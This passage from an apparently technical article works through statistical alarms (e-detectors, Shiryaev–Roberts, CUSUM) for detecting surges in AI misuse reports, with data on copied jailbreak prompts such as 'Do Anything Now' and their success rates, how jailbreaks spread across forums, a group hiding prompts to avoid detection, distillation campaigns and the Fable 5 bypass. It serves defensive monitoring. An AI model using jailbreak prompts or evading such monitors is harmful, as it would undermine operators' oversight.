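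The argument still works if the length of the watch depends on the data. Suppose an analyst stays longer on days when the score looks high and goes home early on other days, and these shifts would average ten hours in normal times. The chance of a false alarm during the analyst's first shift is then at most 10/1,000, or 1%, and the same limit holds for any other rule for when to leave that gives the same average. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm satisfying this limit for every data-dependent watch is the first crossing of b by some e-detector. The fixed-time limit t/b does not guarantee this, even together with a long average run length.

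Some ordinary alarms with a long average run length are designed to break the limit. In one of Ramdas's examples, the measurements follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The alarm goes off if the first measurement is more than 1.28 above the mean, or if any later one is more than 2.36 above it. The average run length is exactly 100, but the chance of a false alarm on the first measurement is 10%, compared with at most 1% for an e-detector with b = 100.

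This fast start helps when the mean has already risen before monitoring begins. If it has risen by one standard deviation, the first measurement sets off the alarm 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the best e-detector. However, the worst-case average delay rises from 10.8 measurements to 11.5. Such a rule might suit a company that starts monitoring on the day it releases a model and expects trouble at once. For a stream that runs for months, the t/b limit seems worth having, particularly since the methods above already provide it.

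### Weighting the start times

Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM will normally raise a false alarm eventually, because the supply of new stakes never ends. An operator who wants the stricter guarantee, a chance of at most one in 1,000 of ever having a false alarm, has to limit the total money instead. Gambler j gets a stake of π_j, and the stakes for all hours, for ever, add up to at most 1. The recursion becomes

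M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + π_t).

Adding the stakes not yet allocated to this score gives an ordinary test martingale that starts from at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies again. Saha and Ramdas present both the weighted and unweighted sums for data in which each observation depends on the one before.

A convenient choice is π_j = 1/(j(j + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which adds up to exactly 1. The gambler who arrives at hour 1,000 starts with about one millionth of a unit, which is 13.8 log units below a full stake. During a surge the gambler gains 2.16 log units an hour, so a surge that starts at hour 1,000 takes about 6.4 hours longer to detect than it would with full stakes. For a surge at hour 10,000, after nearly 14 months, the extra delay is about 8.5 hours. Each doubling of the time before the surge adds around 40 minutes.

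This adds a modest delay for the likelihood ratio, and the total of about ten hours is much better than 877. The delay is longer for the linear bet because it gains so little per hour. Near λ = 1, it takes as much as 36 hours to make up 13.8 log units.

With full stakes, by contrast, the delay doesn't depend on how long the log is, which is probably why most work on change detection requires a long average run length.

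### How short the delay can be

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved in February 2026 that no alarm can do much better than

log b / (smallest KL divergence between the surge and the null)

when b is large. "Smallest" matters because the null usually contains many distributions, and the operator doesn't know which one describes normal traffic. The delay here is the average for the least favourable start time, and the observations are independent and identically distributed before the change and again after it.

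The proof divides time into blocks of f hours, slightly shorter than this delay. If the average run length is at least b, there must be a block in which the chance of a false alarm, given that none came before, is at most f/b. If the surge starts at the beginning of that block, the data from so few hours are very unlikely to be at least b times more probable under the surge than under the null. An alarm that almost never sounds in that block in normal times therefore rarely sounds there during the surge either.

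For a surge to 30, the formula again gives 3.2 hours if the null hypothesis is that counts are Poisson with a mean of at most 20. If the null is only that the mean is at most 20, the formula gives 18 hours, the same as the best linear bet, because the smallest divergence equals that bet's growth rate. This equality always holds for bounded data.

The linear bet is slow because it has to allow for a baseline that few operators would recognise. Among all distributions with mean 20, the one most like the surge has no reports in about 31% of hours and an average of 29 in the others. Its busy hours look almost exactly like surge hours, so an alarm that assumes nothing beyond the mean has to wait until a run of busy hours with no silent ones becomes implausible under this baseline.

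Ram and Ramdas also built an alarm that reaches the limit for bounded data. It runs a Shiryaev–Roberts score for every linear bet in a fine grid of values of λ and takes a weighted average of the scores. As b grows, its delay divided by log b approaches the best possible value for every surge, and the alarm doesn't need the surge's size or distribution as an input. Hourly counts have no natural upper bound, but the operator can cap them, for example by recording anything above 100 as 100. Capping can only lower the mean, so the null still holds. The alarm is optimal only in the limit of large b, however, and at b = 1,000 the weights on the grid can add several hours to the delay.

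The table compares the three bets at b = 1,000, for a surge from 20 to 30 reports an hour with Poisson counts. The rough delay is log b divided by the bet's growth rate. The last column uses a formula from Shin and colleagues, which takes the rough delay and adds one hour plus the variance of log L divided by the square of its mean. The result is an upper bound on the average delay after the worst possible history, so it also holds when attackers choose when to start.

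| Increment | One test, never restarted (surge at hour 1,000) | Rough delay with restarts | Upper limit on average delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 877 hours | 3 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Linear bet, λ near 1 | 85 hours | 18 hours | 19 hours |
| Linear bet, λ = 0.5 | 61 hours | 32 hours | 33 hours |

The figures with restarts describe a single gambler who starts from 1 when the surge begins. The Shiryaev–Roberts total also includes any money earlier gamblers still have. This makes little difference with the likelihood ratio, which ruins them within hours, but a lot with the linear bet. Near λ = 1, the linear bet's total is typically around 50 after a long quiet period, and a surge then needs only about 8 hours to raise it to 1,000. The linear bet is therefore faster in practice than the figure of 18 hours suggests. CUSUM follows only the richest gambler, so it gets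 much less of this head start.

Some surges may be undetectable in principle, because the null is broad enough to produce data that looks the same. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, November 2026) gives the exact condition for independent, identically distributed data. Suppose the operator wants a long average run length, the t/b limit and, for each possible surge, a delay that grows no faster than log b. All three are possible together if and only if there is a countable list of events, each defined on a fixed number of observations, such that every surge makes at least one of them more likely than any distribution in the null does.

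The surge to 30 passes this test with a single hour, which brings 25 or more reports with probability 84%. If the mean is at most 20, that probability can't exceed 20/25, or 80%, whatever the distribution. The margin is small, but any margin is enough because bets on the event can accumulate over many hours.

The t/b limit is essential to this theorem. Ramdas constructs a case where no bet can grow at a steady exponential rate, yet an alarm with the required average run length detects the change within two observations on average.

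### After the alarm

If reviewers investigate an alarm and find nothing unusual, the operator can reset the score to zero and continue. The same count of stakes still applies. Each false alarm uses up at least b units of money, and the gamblers bring in only one unit an hour, so the expected number of false alarms over any period is at most its length in hours divided by b. With b = 1,000, that is at most about nine in a normal year. Ramdas shows that under this condition the j-th false alarm comes no sooner than hour j · b on average. The chance of five false alarms within the first 1,000 hours is at most 20%.

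Resetting the detector isn't enough after a real surge. If reports keep arriving at 30 an hour, a detector that still bets against a baseline of 20 will sound again about every four hours. The operator has to deal with the cause or choose a new baseline, and either way needs to know when the surge began. Reviewers want to read the conversations from its first hours, and anyone re-estimating normal traffic needs to leave the surge out.

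The first guess from CUSUM is the hour when the currently richest gambler arrived, which is hour 3 in the six-hour example. A single busy or quiet hour can shift this guess, so a range of plausible hours is more useful.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, show how to calculate such a range after any alarm, including one whose inner workings are unknown. When the baseline and surge distributions are both known, the procedure tests each hour t up to the alarm as a possible start:

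1. Look for evidence that the surge had already begun before t. Multiply the likelihood ratios L backwards from hour t − 1 and note the highest product.
2. Look for evidence that traffic was still normal after t. Multiply the inverses, 1/L, forwards from hour t and again note the highest product.
3. Keep t in the range if the larger of the two numbers is below 2/(α · r_t). Here α is the accepted chance of error, and r_t is the probability that the alarm would have stayed silent until hour t in normal times, which the operator can estimate by simulation.

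In the example, α = 10% and r_t is very close to 1, so the limit is about 20. Hour 1 is excluded because a surge starting then would include the two ordinary hours, and the inverses of their likelihood ratios multiply to 44. Hour 5 is excluded because hours 3 and 4 would then have been normal, and their likelihood ratios multiply to 114. Hour 6 is excluded for the same reason as hour 5. Hours 2, 3 and 4 remain, with scores of 2.9, 0.3 and 3.9, so the 90% range runs from hour 2 to hour 4.

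This 90% applies only when the alarm sounded after the surge had started. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can drop this condition if the alarm has a finite average run length. Such an alarm sometimes sounds before any surge has started, and then no hour up to the alarm can be the right answer. With the weighted stakes, the probability of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, so a 90% range contains the true start with probability at least 0.9 · 0.999, or 89.9%, without any condition.

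The range also tends to be wider when the surge comes long after the alarm started running. By then r_t has fallen, so the limit in step 3 is higher and excludes fewer hours.

A newer method works when the operator doesn't know the distributions. It assumes only that the counts are exchangeable before the change and, separately, after it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, replace the likelihood ratios with bets on ranks. If the change started at hour t, each later count is equally likely to have any rank among the counts since t, so a tendency towards high or low ranks is evidence that the change didn't start at t.

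Such bets are slower. In the version that Saha and Ramdas use in their experiments, one observation can multiply the evidence by at most 1.5. Ruling out an hour at the 10% level takes a factor of at least 10, so it takes at least six observations. The likelihood-ratio alarm often sounds only four hours into a surge. An operator who uses hourly counts may therefore have to either wait for more data before ruling out hours that are too early or rank shorter intervals.

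The method calculates the two ends of the range separately. Hours before the earliest plausible start can go into the estimate of normal traffic. Reports that arrived after the latest plausible start come from the surge period, but not all of them are due to the surge. If reports arrive at 30 an hour against a baseline of 20, about two in three would have arrived without it.

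## How misuse reports arrive in practice

Some reports arrive within seconds of the misuse and others weeks later, and one incident can produce thousands of reports or none. The examples so far simplify this by treating each report as a separate event, logged in the hour the misuse happens.

### Where reports come from, and how fast

Classifiers are the fastest source of misuse reports. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic runs several at once, each checking for one type of harm during the conversation. It also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and takes reports from users.

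Flags that arrive quickly can still overlap. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes about a million ChatGPT conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering the public free access in exchange for permission to record. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and a second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. If an operator logged every flag as a separate report, about a quarter of the reports would be duplicates.

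Counting each message once removes the duplicates but leaves another problem. If the operator had started with Moderation alone and later added Detoxify, the share of flagged messages would have jumped from 6.05% to 10.46%. That is a bigger relative jump than the one from 20 reports an hour to 30, and no user would have done anything differently. (Keeping only the messages that both tools flag isn't a good solution either. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most turned out to be toxic.)

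Reports from users come later and need more checking. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the user alleged, and sometimes find none. An alarm for a single category of misuse can therefore either use the user's label, which is available at once, or wait for the reviewer's. OpenAI publishes only annual medians for its handling times, which don't show how long the slowest decisions took.

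When some reports arrive a day late, most of the evidence of a surge can be missing on its first day. Suppose that half of the 20 reports an hour come from classifiers and half from users who take a day to complain. If misuse rises by half, 15 reports an hour arrive from classifiers on the first day, but users still send 10 an hour about the day before. With 25 reports an hour in total, the likelihood-ratio bet on 30 gains on average only 0.14 log units an hour instead of 2.16, so whether the alarm sounds that day depends mostly on chance.

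Review backlogs can be worse. Suppose the operator counts only confirmed reports, in the hour when reviewers confirm them, and the team can handle 24 an hour. The hourly count then never exceeds 24, however large the surge. Each hour multiplies the gamblers' wealth by at most 0.76, so the Shiryaev–Roberts score can never rise above 3.2, and the alarm doesn't go off even as the queue grows. A team that clears a weekend's queue on Monday morning causes the opposite error, because confirmations jump when there has been no surge.

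The simplest remedy is to count each report in the hour it arrives, before anyone reviews it. Dating reports by the time of the conversation would show more precisely when a surge began, but late reports would change hourly counts that the gamblers have already bet on.

Duplicates also arise later in the process. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or piece of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, and OpenAI includes supplementary reports in its totals. In its EU figures, OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions.

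Far fewer reports come from bug bounties and outside researchers, and these usually describe a technique rather than an act of misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. This shortens the wait after a submission, but the time a researcher spends finding and writing up the technique still adds to the delay.

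Governments rarely send misuse reports, at least through formal channels. In 2025, OpenAI received no orders from EU member states' authorities under the Digital Services Act.

Sometimes outsiders can count the misuse themselves. In early January 2026 the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of images that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted publicly on X, and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or digitally undressed somebody (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the total at around 3 million between December 29 and January 9, and notes that restrictions came only after a public outcry. At such rates any of the alarms described above would have sounded within the hour, so acting on the numbers mattered more than detecting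 the surge faster.

### Copied prompts and coordinated accounts

The Poisson model suits reports from many people who act independently. Much of the jailbreaking in WildChat did not look independent. Zhao and colleagues found that many users pasted exact copies of prompts circulating online, and they counted uses of the seven most prominent.

| Copied prompt | Occurrences | Distinct users | Occurrences per user |
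|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

Together these prompts account for 9,845 occurrences from at most 1,297 users. The counts cover the whole collection period, so they don't show whether a user's 18 pastes all came in one evening or were spread over a year. If they came in one evening, the hourly counts were not independent.

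The number of reports also depends on whether the classifier checks the user's messages or the model's responses. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either tool flagged the model's response. By that measure, Do Anything Now worked 16% of the time and Narotica 62%. An operator who checks only responses would log about 370 reports for Do Anything Now and 2,400 for Narotica, even though more than twice as many people used Do Anything Now. The share of toxic responses also fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update.

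*JailbreakHunter* (2024), a study of how to find jailbreak prompts in large collections of conversations, points out that anonymous public services usually see more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. WildChat users didn't need an account, so the dataset is a poor guide to how common jailbreaking is elsewhere. The habit of copying prompts seems more likely to carry over to other services, since the same prompts are available to everyone.

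A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, shows how much copying can distort overall traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time and found huge spikes in daily conversations after September 2024. They traced much of this to what they call API-like use, large numbers of prompts that follow a fixed template, as if a program had sent them. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. By this definition, 774 templates made up 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common made up over 15%. The most common template appeared about 200,000 times.

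Removing the templated conversations shrank the spikes by more than half but didn't eliminate them. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that their strict definition misses other automated use, and they limited their main analysis to the period before September 2024.

Most of these templates were for tasks unrelated to misuse, such as translation or labelling names in a text, but they could still set off an alarm. In the service described earlier, 200,000 ordinary conversations produce about 20 flags. If the same number all came from one template containing a phrase that the classifier mistakes for misuse, that one error could produce thousands of flags. Dividing by traffic wouldn't fix this, because the share of flagged conversations would rise too.

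Deliberate campaigns produce the same pattern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account, to train their own models. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. In another, the developer redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Counting accounts or exchanges would give thousands of events, although Anthropic attributes them all to three organisations.

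### How shared prompts spread

A new jailbreak reaches its users gradually. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts posted online, found that they generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. One group's prompts spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because members had asked each other not to share them in order to avoid detection.

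A surge may build in steps over weeks as one community after another picks up the same prompt. This is harder to detect than a single jump from 20 reports an hour to 30. A bet on 30 loses money while the rate is still at 22 or 23, and splitting the stake, as described earlier, helps only if one of the bets is on a small increase.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled a dataset to study this kind of spread. It covers ten months of 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The harmless requests are real and come from WildChat. The jailbreaks are a mixture:

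- About 900 are prompts that people really posted on forums and prompt-sharing sites, which the researchers checked by hand. Most of these had no harmful question attached, so the researchers added one.
- About 3,000 are simulated. The researchers took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, and used 188 archived snapshots of the site to estimate each prompt's votes on each day. They then drew ten prompts a day at random.

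Half the time, the draws imitate a novice choosing something well known, and a prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to its net votes. The other half, they imitate an experienced user following the latest trend, and the chance is proportional to how fast the prompt's votes are rising. In the resulting data, one prompt after another comes to dominate the daily sample.

This is reasonable evidence that the mix of jailbreaks changes, though votes are only a proxy for use. It doesn't show whether the number of jailbreaks surges, because the simulation fixes that number at ten a day. It also leaves out each prompt's early growth, because Piet and colleagues added a prompt to the data only on the day its net votes peaked. An alarm is most useful before that day.

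### What the published totals can test

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every half-year. The hourly averages and the percentages in the table follow from its figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Average per hour | Appeals | Successful appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 250 | 36,000 | 1,500 (4%) | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 160 | 35,000 | 1,000 (3%) | Anthropic, August 2025 |
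| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 330 | 52,000 | 1,700 (3%) | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 2,600 | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) | Anthropic, July 2026 |

These totals rule out a constant rate. If bans were independent events at a fixed rate, two half-years with about a million bans each would typically differ by a thousand or two, but the actual differences run from hundreds of thousands to millions. These differences don't by themselves show that misuse surged, because the number of users and the methods of detection presumably changed too. Anthropic also changed how it describes the bans. Its first two reports described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, and since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The jump in successful appeals in 2026 suggests that the company was banning a different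 mix of accounts or making more mistakes.

Half-year totals can't test an hourly model, because they don't show whether hourly counts vary as a Poisson distribution predicts or whether one busy hour tends to follow another. They would also hide the surges that matter here. At 20 reports an hour, a half-year brings about 87,000 reports, with a standard deviation of 295 under the Poisson model. A surge to 30 reports an hour that lasts a day adds only 240, which is less than one standard deviation.

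Ban counts differ from report counts because an account can attract many reports before it is banned, or none. Anthropic says one network of resellers in the distillation campaigns ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning that network would have added more to the ban total than two average days did in late 2025.

Other published figures have the same limits. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, an average of 29 an hour. The running example is therefore on a realistic scale, but an operator can't work out from the average what a normal hour looks like.

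### Fable 5: a response without a surge

The most drastic response to a jailbreak so far, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 described earlier, had little to do with the number of reports. The controls followed a reported bypass and came three days after the model's release. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

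It is not entirely clear how many reports lay behind the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, described reports about researchers at Amazon and several other companies. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the problem and disable access immediately.

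The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The administration stressed that its source was highly credible. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, and they could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day, after nearly three weeks without it.

On either account, only a few reports were decisive. At 20 reports an hour, an operator receives about 1,440 in three days, give or take 38, so a handful more would not stand out. The likelihood-ratio bet gives every report the same weight, whether it comes from an annoyed user or from a team of experts with a working demonstration. Giving expert reports more weight wouldn't solve this, because the operator would need to know how often they normally arrive, and they are too rare to estimate that rate reliably.

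So expert reports need a separate route, in which someone judges each one on its merits. Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Ease of access also matters for the counts, because a technique that anyone can find online is likely to show up in them eventually. CNAS wants the US government to have its own standing process for receiving, reproducing and assessing reported jailbreaks.

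Anthropic's response also changed the stream of reports. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Those extra flags could have set off a false alarm in a system that kept the old baseline after July 1.

### The missing data

No AI provider appears to have published its misuse reports with individual timestamps. Providers release half-yearly or yearly totals, along with case studies of particular operations. The case studies show how attackers work, but each covers only what one company saw. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use several AI models.

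WildChat is probably the nearest public substitute. Its conversations include timestamps and results from the Moderation tool, so anyone can count flagged messages by the hour. It has about 160,000 flagged messages over nearly 13 months, an average of 17 an hour, which is close to the 20 in the running example. But the flags come only from a classifier, and the dataset has no user complaints or review queue. Nearly nine in ten flagged messages concern sexual content. The researchers running the service also suspended its GPT-4 version from July to October 2023 for lack of money. Hicke and Tomlinson report that WildChat's users resemble the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot more than typical ones.

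An operator therefore has to check the assumptions against the company's own logs. Each entry should record the report's category, when the conversation took place, when the report arrived, when a reviewer decided on it, who or what sent it, and which version of the classifier was running. The log also needs some way to link reports that share an account, a prompt or a campaign. Without those links, the operator can't tell 30 people who each found a new jailbreak from one person who pasted an old one 30 times.

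## Clustered reports: how bursts cause false alarms, and the repairs

Thirty reports from one person are much weaker evidence of a change than 30 from separate people, but the likelihood-ratio bet gives both the same weight. Clusters can cause false alarms in two ways. Several reports may arrive within the same hour, or a busy hour may make the next hour likely to be busy too. The linear bet handles the first problem but not the second.

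### Reports that come in fives

Suppose normal traffic consists of small campaigns that each produce five reports at once. Campaigns start independently at an average of four an hour, so the hourly count is X = 5 · N, where N is Poisson with mean 4. The average is still 20 reports an hour, but the variance is 100 instead of 20. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed.

The likelihood-ratio increment, 1.5^X · e^(−10), then has the expected value

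e^(−10) · e^(4(1.5^5 − 1)) = e^16.4,

or about 13 million, when it should be 1. Nearly all of that comes from extremely busy hours that almost never happen. In a typical hour the gambler still loses money, and log wealth still falls by 1.89 on average.

In practice, the damage comes from moderately rare hours. A single hour with 42 or more reports multiplies a new gambler's stake by more than 1,000 and sets off the alarm. The chance of such an hour is about 0.001% if reports arrive separately. It rises to 2.1% if they come in fives, because nine or more campaigns in the same hour then set off the alarm. The average run length is therefore at most 47 hours instead of the promised 1,000. Runs of fairly busy hours also cause false alarms, and with CUSUM the average is only about 24 hours.

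The increment can be rewritten as

1.5^(5N) · e^(−10) = (1.5^N · e^(−2))^5.

The expression in brackets is the likelihood ratio for a rise from four campaigns an hour to six, which is a fair bet. The operator counts every campaign five times, which raises this ratio to the fifth power. When one gambler's wealth reaches 1,000, the real evidence is therefore about 4, the fifth root of 1,000. For a single test that is never restarted, Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm to one in four instead of one in 1,000.

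The linear bet stays valid because it depends only on the mean, but it gets slower. If a surge raises the number of campaigns from four an hour to six, the average log growth with λ near 1 is about 0.30, versus 0.39 for separate reports, and the rough delay rises from 18 hours to 23. The quadratic bet fails because it also relies on the variance, and its expected increment is 3.

### Busy spells and quiet spells

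Now suppose that reports arrive separately but the rate switches between 10 and 30 an hour, with a one-in-12 chance of switching after any given hour. The long-run average is again 20, but after several busy hours the expected count for the next hour is about 28. The expected increment is then about 1.4 for the linear bet with λ near 1 and about 136 for the likelihood ratio, so neither guarantee holds.

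While it lasts, a busy spell looks exactly like the surge in the running example. The likelihood-ratio alarm takes about four hours to detect such a surge, and roughly three in four busy spells last that long. Its first false alarm comes after about 14 hours on average, and an operator who resets the detector after each one gets two or three false alarms a day. The linear bet with λ near 1 needs about 14 hours of busy traffic to raise the Shiryaev–Roberts score to 1,000. About a third of busy spells last that long, so its first false alarm comes after two or three days.

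The two streams are hard to tell apart by the variance of their hourly counts, which is 100 in the first and 120 in the second. They differ more clearly in the correlation between one hour's count and the next, which is zero for the campaigns of five and 0.69 for the alternating spells. Correlations that high occur in real counts. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (Weiß, 2024) uses a model of arrivals at a children's hospital emergency department in which the correlation between successive five-minute counts is 0.78.

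Real bursts seldom switch on and off by themselves. More often one report leads to others, for instance when a user posts a working prompt and readers try it. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, which seismologists use for aftershocks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes*, write the rate at time t as

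rate(t) = μ + α · Σ φ(t − t_i),

where the sum runs over all earlier reports, at times t_i. Here μ is the rate of spontaneous reports, α is the average number of further reports that each report triggers directly, and φ describes how this effect is spread over time. If α were 1 or more, the process would not settle down to a stable rate.

With μ = 4 and α = 0.8, each spontaneous report starts a family that contains 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 reports on average, and the long-run rate is again 20 an hour. About 45% of families consist of a single report, while a few contain dozens. Over long periods, the variance of the report count is 25 times the mean instead of five times. A Hawkes process can also combine both problems, because reports triggered within minutes make the hourly counts overdispersed and those triggered hours later raise the conditional mean after every burst.

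### What happened to other alarms

Industrial quality control and disease surveillance have dealt with clustered counts for decades. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (Weiß, 2023) simulates a chart that tracks a running average of the counts, weighted toward recent ones, and raises an alarm when this average strays too far from its normal value. For independent Poisson counts with mean 5, the average run length before a false alarm was 371 counts. With the same mean but a variance 5/3 as large as the mean, it fell to 93. False alarms became about four times as frequent, even though this overdispersion is mild compared with that of the campaigns of five.

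In the later study, Weiß reset the alarm limits for each kind of count so that the average run length was always about 370. The simulations then show how much allowing for clusters slows detection.

| Normal counts (mean 5) | Distance from the mean that sets off the alarm | Average number of counts to detect a rise to 5.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance equal to the mean | 1.39 | 185 |
| Independent, variance 5/3 of the mean | 1.81 | 205 |
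| Correlation 0.5, variance equal to the mean | 2.12 | 236 |
| Correlation 0.5, variance 5/3 of the mean | 2.78 | 243 |

Detection takes up to a third longer, which seems acceptable. But these limits are right only if the operator models the clusters correctly.

A common way to set such limits is simulation. The operator fits a model to normal traffic, generates many artificial logs from it and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. The resulting threshold is no more reliable than the fitted model. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to outbreak-detection software, uses this method to choose a CUSUM chart threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm over 56 time points below 10%.

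Many disease surveillance systems also have overdispersed counts. Farrington and colleagues' widely used 1996 method therefore lets the variance be a multiple of the mean and estimates that multiple from the data, as *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* explains.

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 detection methods on simulated weekly counts, most of them overdispersed. Within two pairs of methods, the main difference is whether the method assumes a Poisson distribution or a negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variance.

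| Method | False alarms per normal week | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, Poisson | 3.3% | 67.8% |
| Regression, negative binomial | 0.7% | 44.8% |
| Likelihood-ratio chart, Poisson | 15.5% | 75.5% |
| Likelihood-ratio chart, negative binomial | 4.3% | 50.8% |

The nominal false-alarm rate for the two regressions was 0.5%, so the Poisson version gave more than six times as many false alarms as it should have. Allowing for extra variance removed most of these false alarms, but also about a third of the detections. Four versions of CUSUM raised false alarms in 40% to 44% of normal weeks. They ran on default settings, so these rates are weak evidence of how a well-tuned CUSUM would perform.

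In Bédubourg and Le Strat's comparison of all 21 methods, an upward trend in the series nearly tripled the false-alarm rate, while overdispersion raised it by at most 8%. Many of the methods already allow for extra variance, so the average probably understates the effect of overdispersion on those that don't.

The repair can also make a detector not sensitive enough. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six methods on hospital infections and found that a negative binomial CUSUM caught five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while the other five methods caught all seven.

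### Counting campaigns instead of reports

If the operator can tell which reports belong together, the simplest repair is to count each new campaign once. In the first example, the baseline becomes four campaigns an hour and the surge six. The increment is 1.5^N · e^(−2), its average log growth during the surge is 0.43, and the rough delay is

6.9 / 0.43 ≈ 16 hours.

This is five times the 3.2 hours for separate reports, because the same rise in reports now contains a fifth as many independent events. Better analysis of the same data could not avoid the extra hours, because the 3.2-hour figure is correct only if the reports are independent, and these were not.

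The bet is valid if, given the past, the number of new campaigns in the next hour is Poisson with a mean of at most 4. The operator must also group the reports correctly, because even small errors can make the bet invalid. Suppose the grouping misses one campaign in ten and counts its five reports as five separate campaigns. The apparent baseline is then 5.6 an hour. Even if the operator uses this baseline, a bet on a 50% rise has an expected increment of about 5.1 instead of 1. A linear bet on the number of campaigns stays valid despite such errors, as long as they remain as common as they were when the operator set the baseline.

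Counting campaigns also hides their size. If four campaigns an hour grew from five reports each to 500 each, the campaign count wouldn't change.

A less drastic repair is to limit how much any one campaign can contribute. The operator counts at most K reports from each campaign and takes the K-th root of the likelihood ratio. With K = 5, the increment is

L = 1.5^(X/5) · e^(−2),

where X is now the capped count. To see why this works, suppose a campaign contributes J reports, with J between 0 and 5. Then 1.5^(J/5) is at most 1 + 0.5 · J/5, because the curve lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. If campaigns start independently and their capped reports average at most 20 an hour in total, the expected value of 1.5^(X/5) is therefore at most e^(0.5 · 20/5) = e^2, and L has mean at most 1. The campaigns can have any mixture of sizes up to the cap.

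During a surge to 30 capped reports an hour, the delay is again about 16 hours, whatever the mixture. Unlike a campaign count, this score also rises when campaigns grow from two reports each to three. It does not detect growth beyond the cap, and the operator still has to recognise which reports belong together.

Both repairs need a rule for campaigns that last several hours. If a campaign adds to the count every hour it lasts, the conditional mean rises after each large count, which brings back the second kind of clustering. Counting each campaign only in the hour it first appears avoids this.

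The linear bet on plain reports needs no grouping. Its delay of roughly 23 hours is only seven hours longer than the campaign count's, so it seems the better choice for an operator who doesn't trust the links in the log. It also responds when campaigns get larger. If there are still four an hour but each brings seven or eight reports instead of five, the linear bet with λ around 0.9 raises the alarm in about 30 hours.

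### Forecasting the next hour

None of these repairs helps with busy spells, because there the conditional mean itself moves. The remedy is to replace the fixed baseline of 20 with a forecast, m_t, which the operator calculates from the log before each hour begins. The linear bet becomes

L_t = 1 + λ(X_t/m_t − 1),

and it is valid whenever the expected next count given the past is at most m_t. The likelihood ratio for a rise by half becomes 1.5^(X_t) · e^(−m_t/2), which also needs the count to be Poisson around the forecast.

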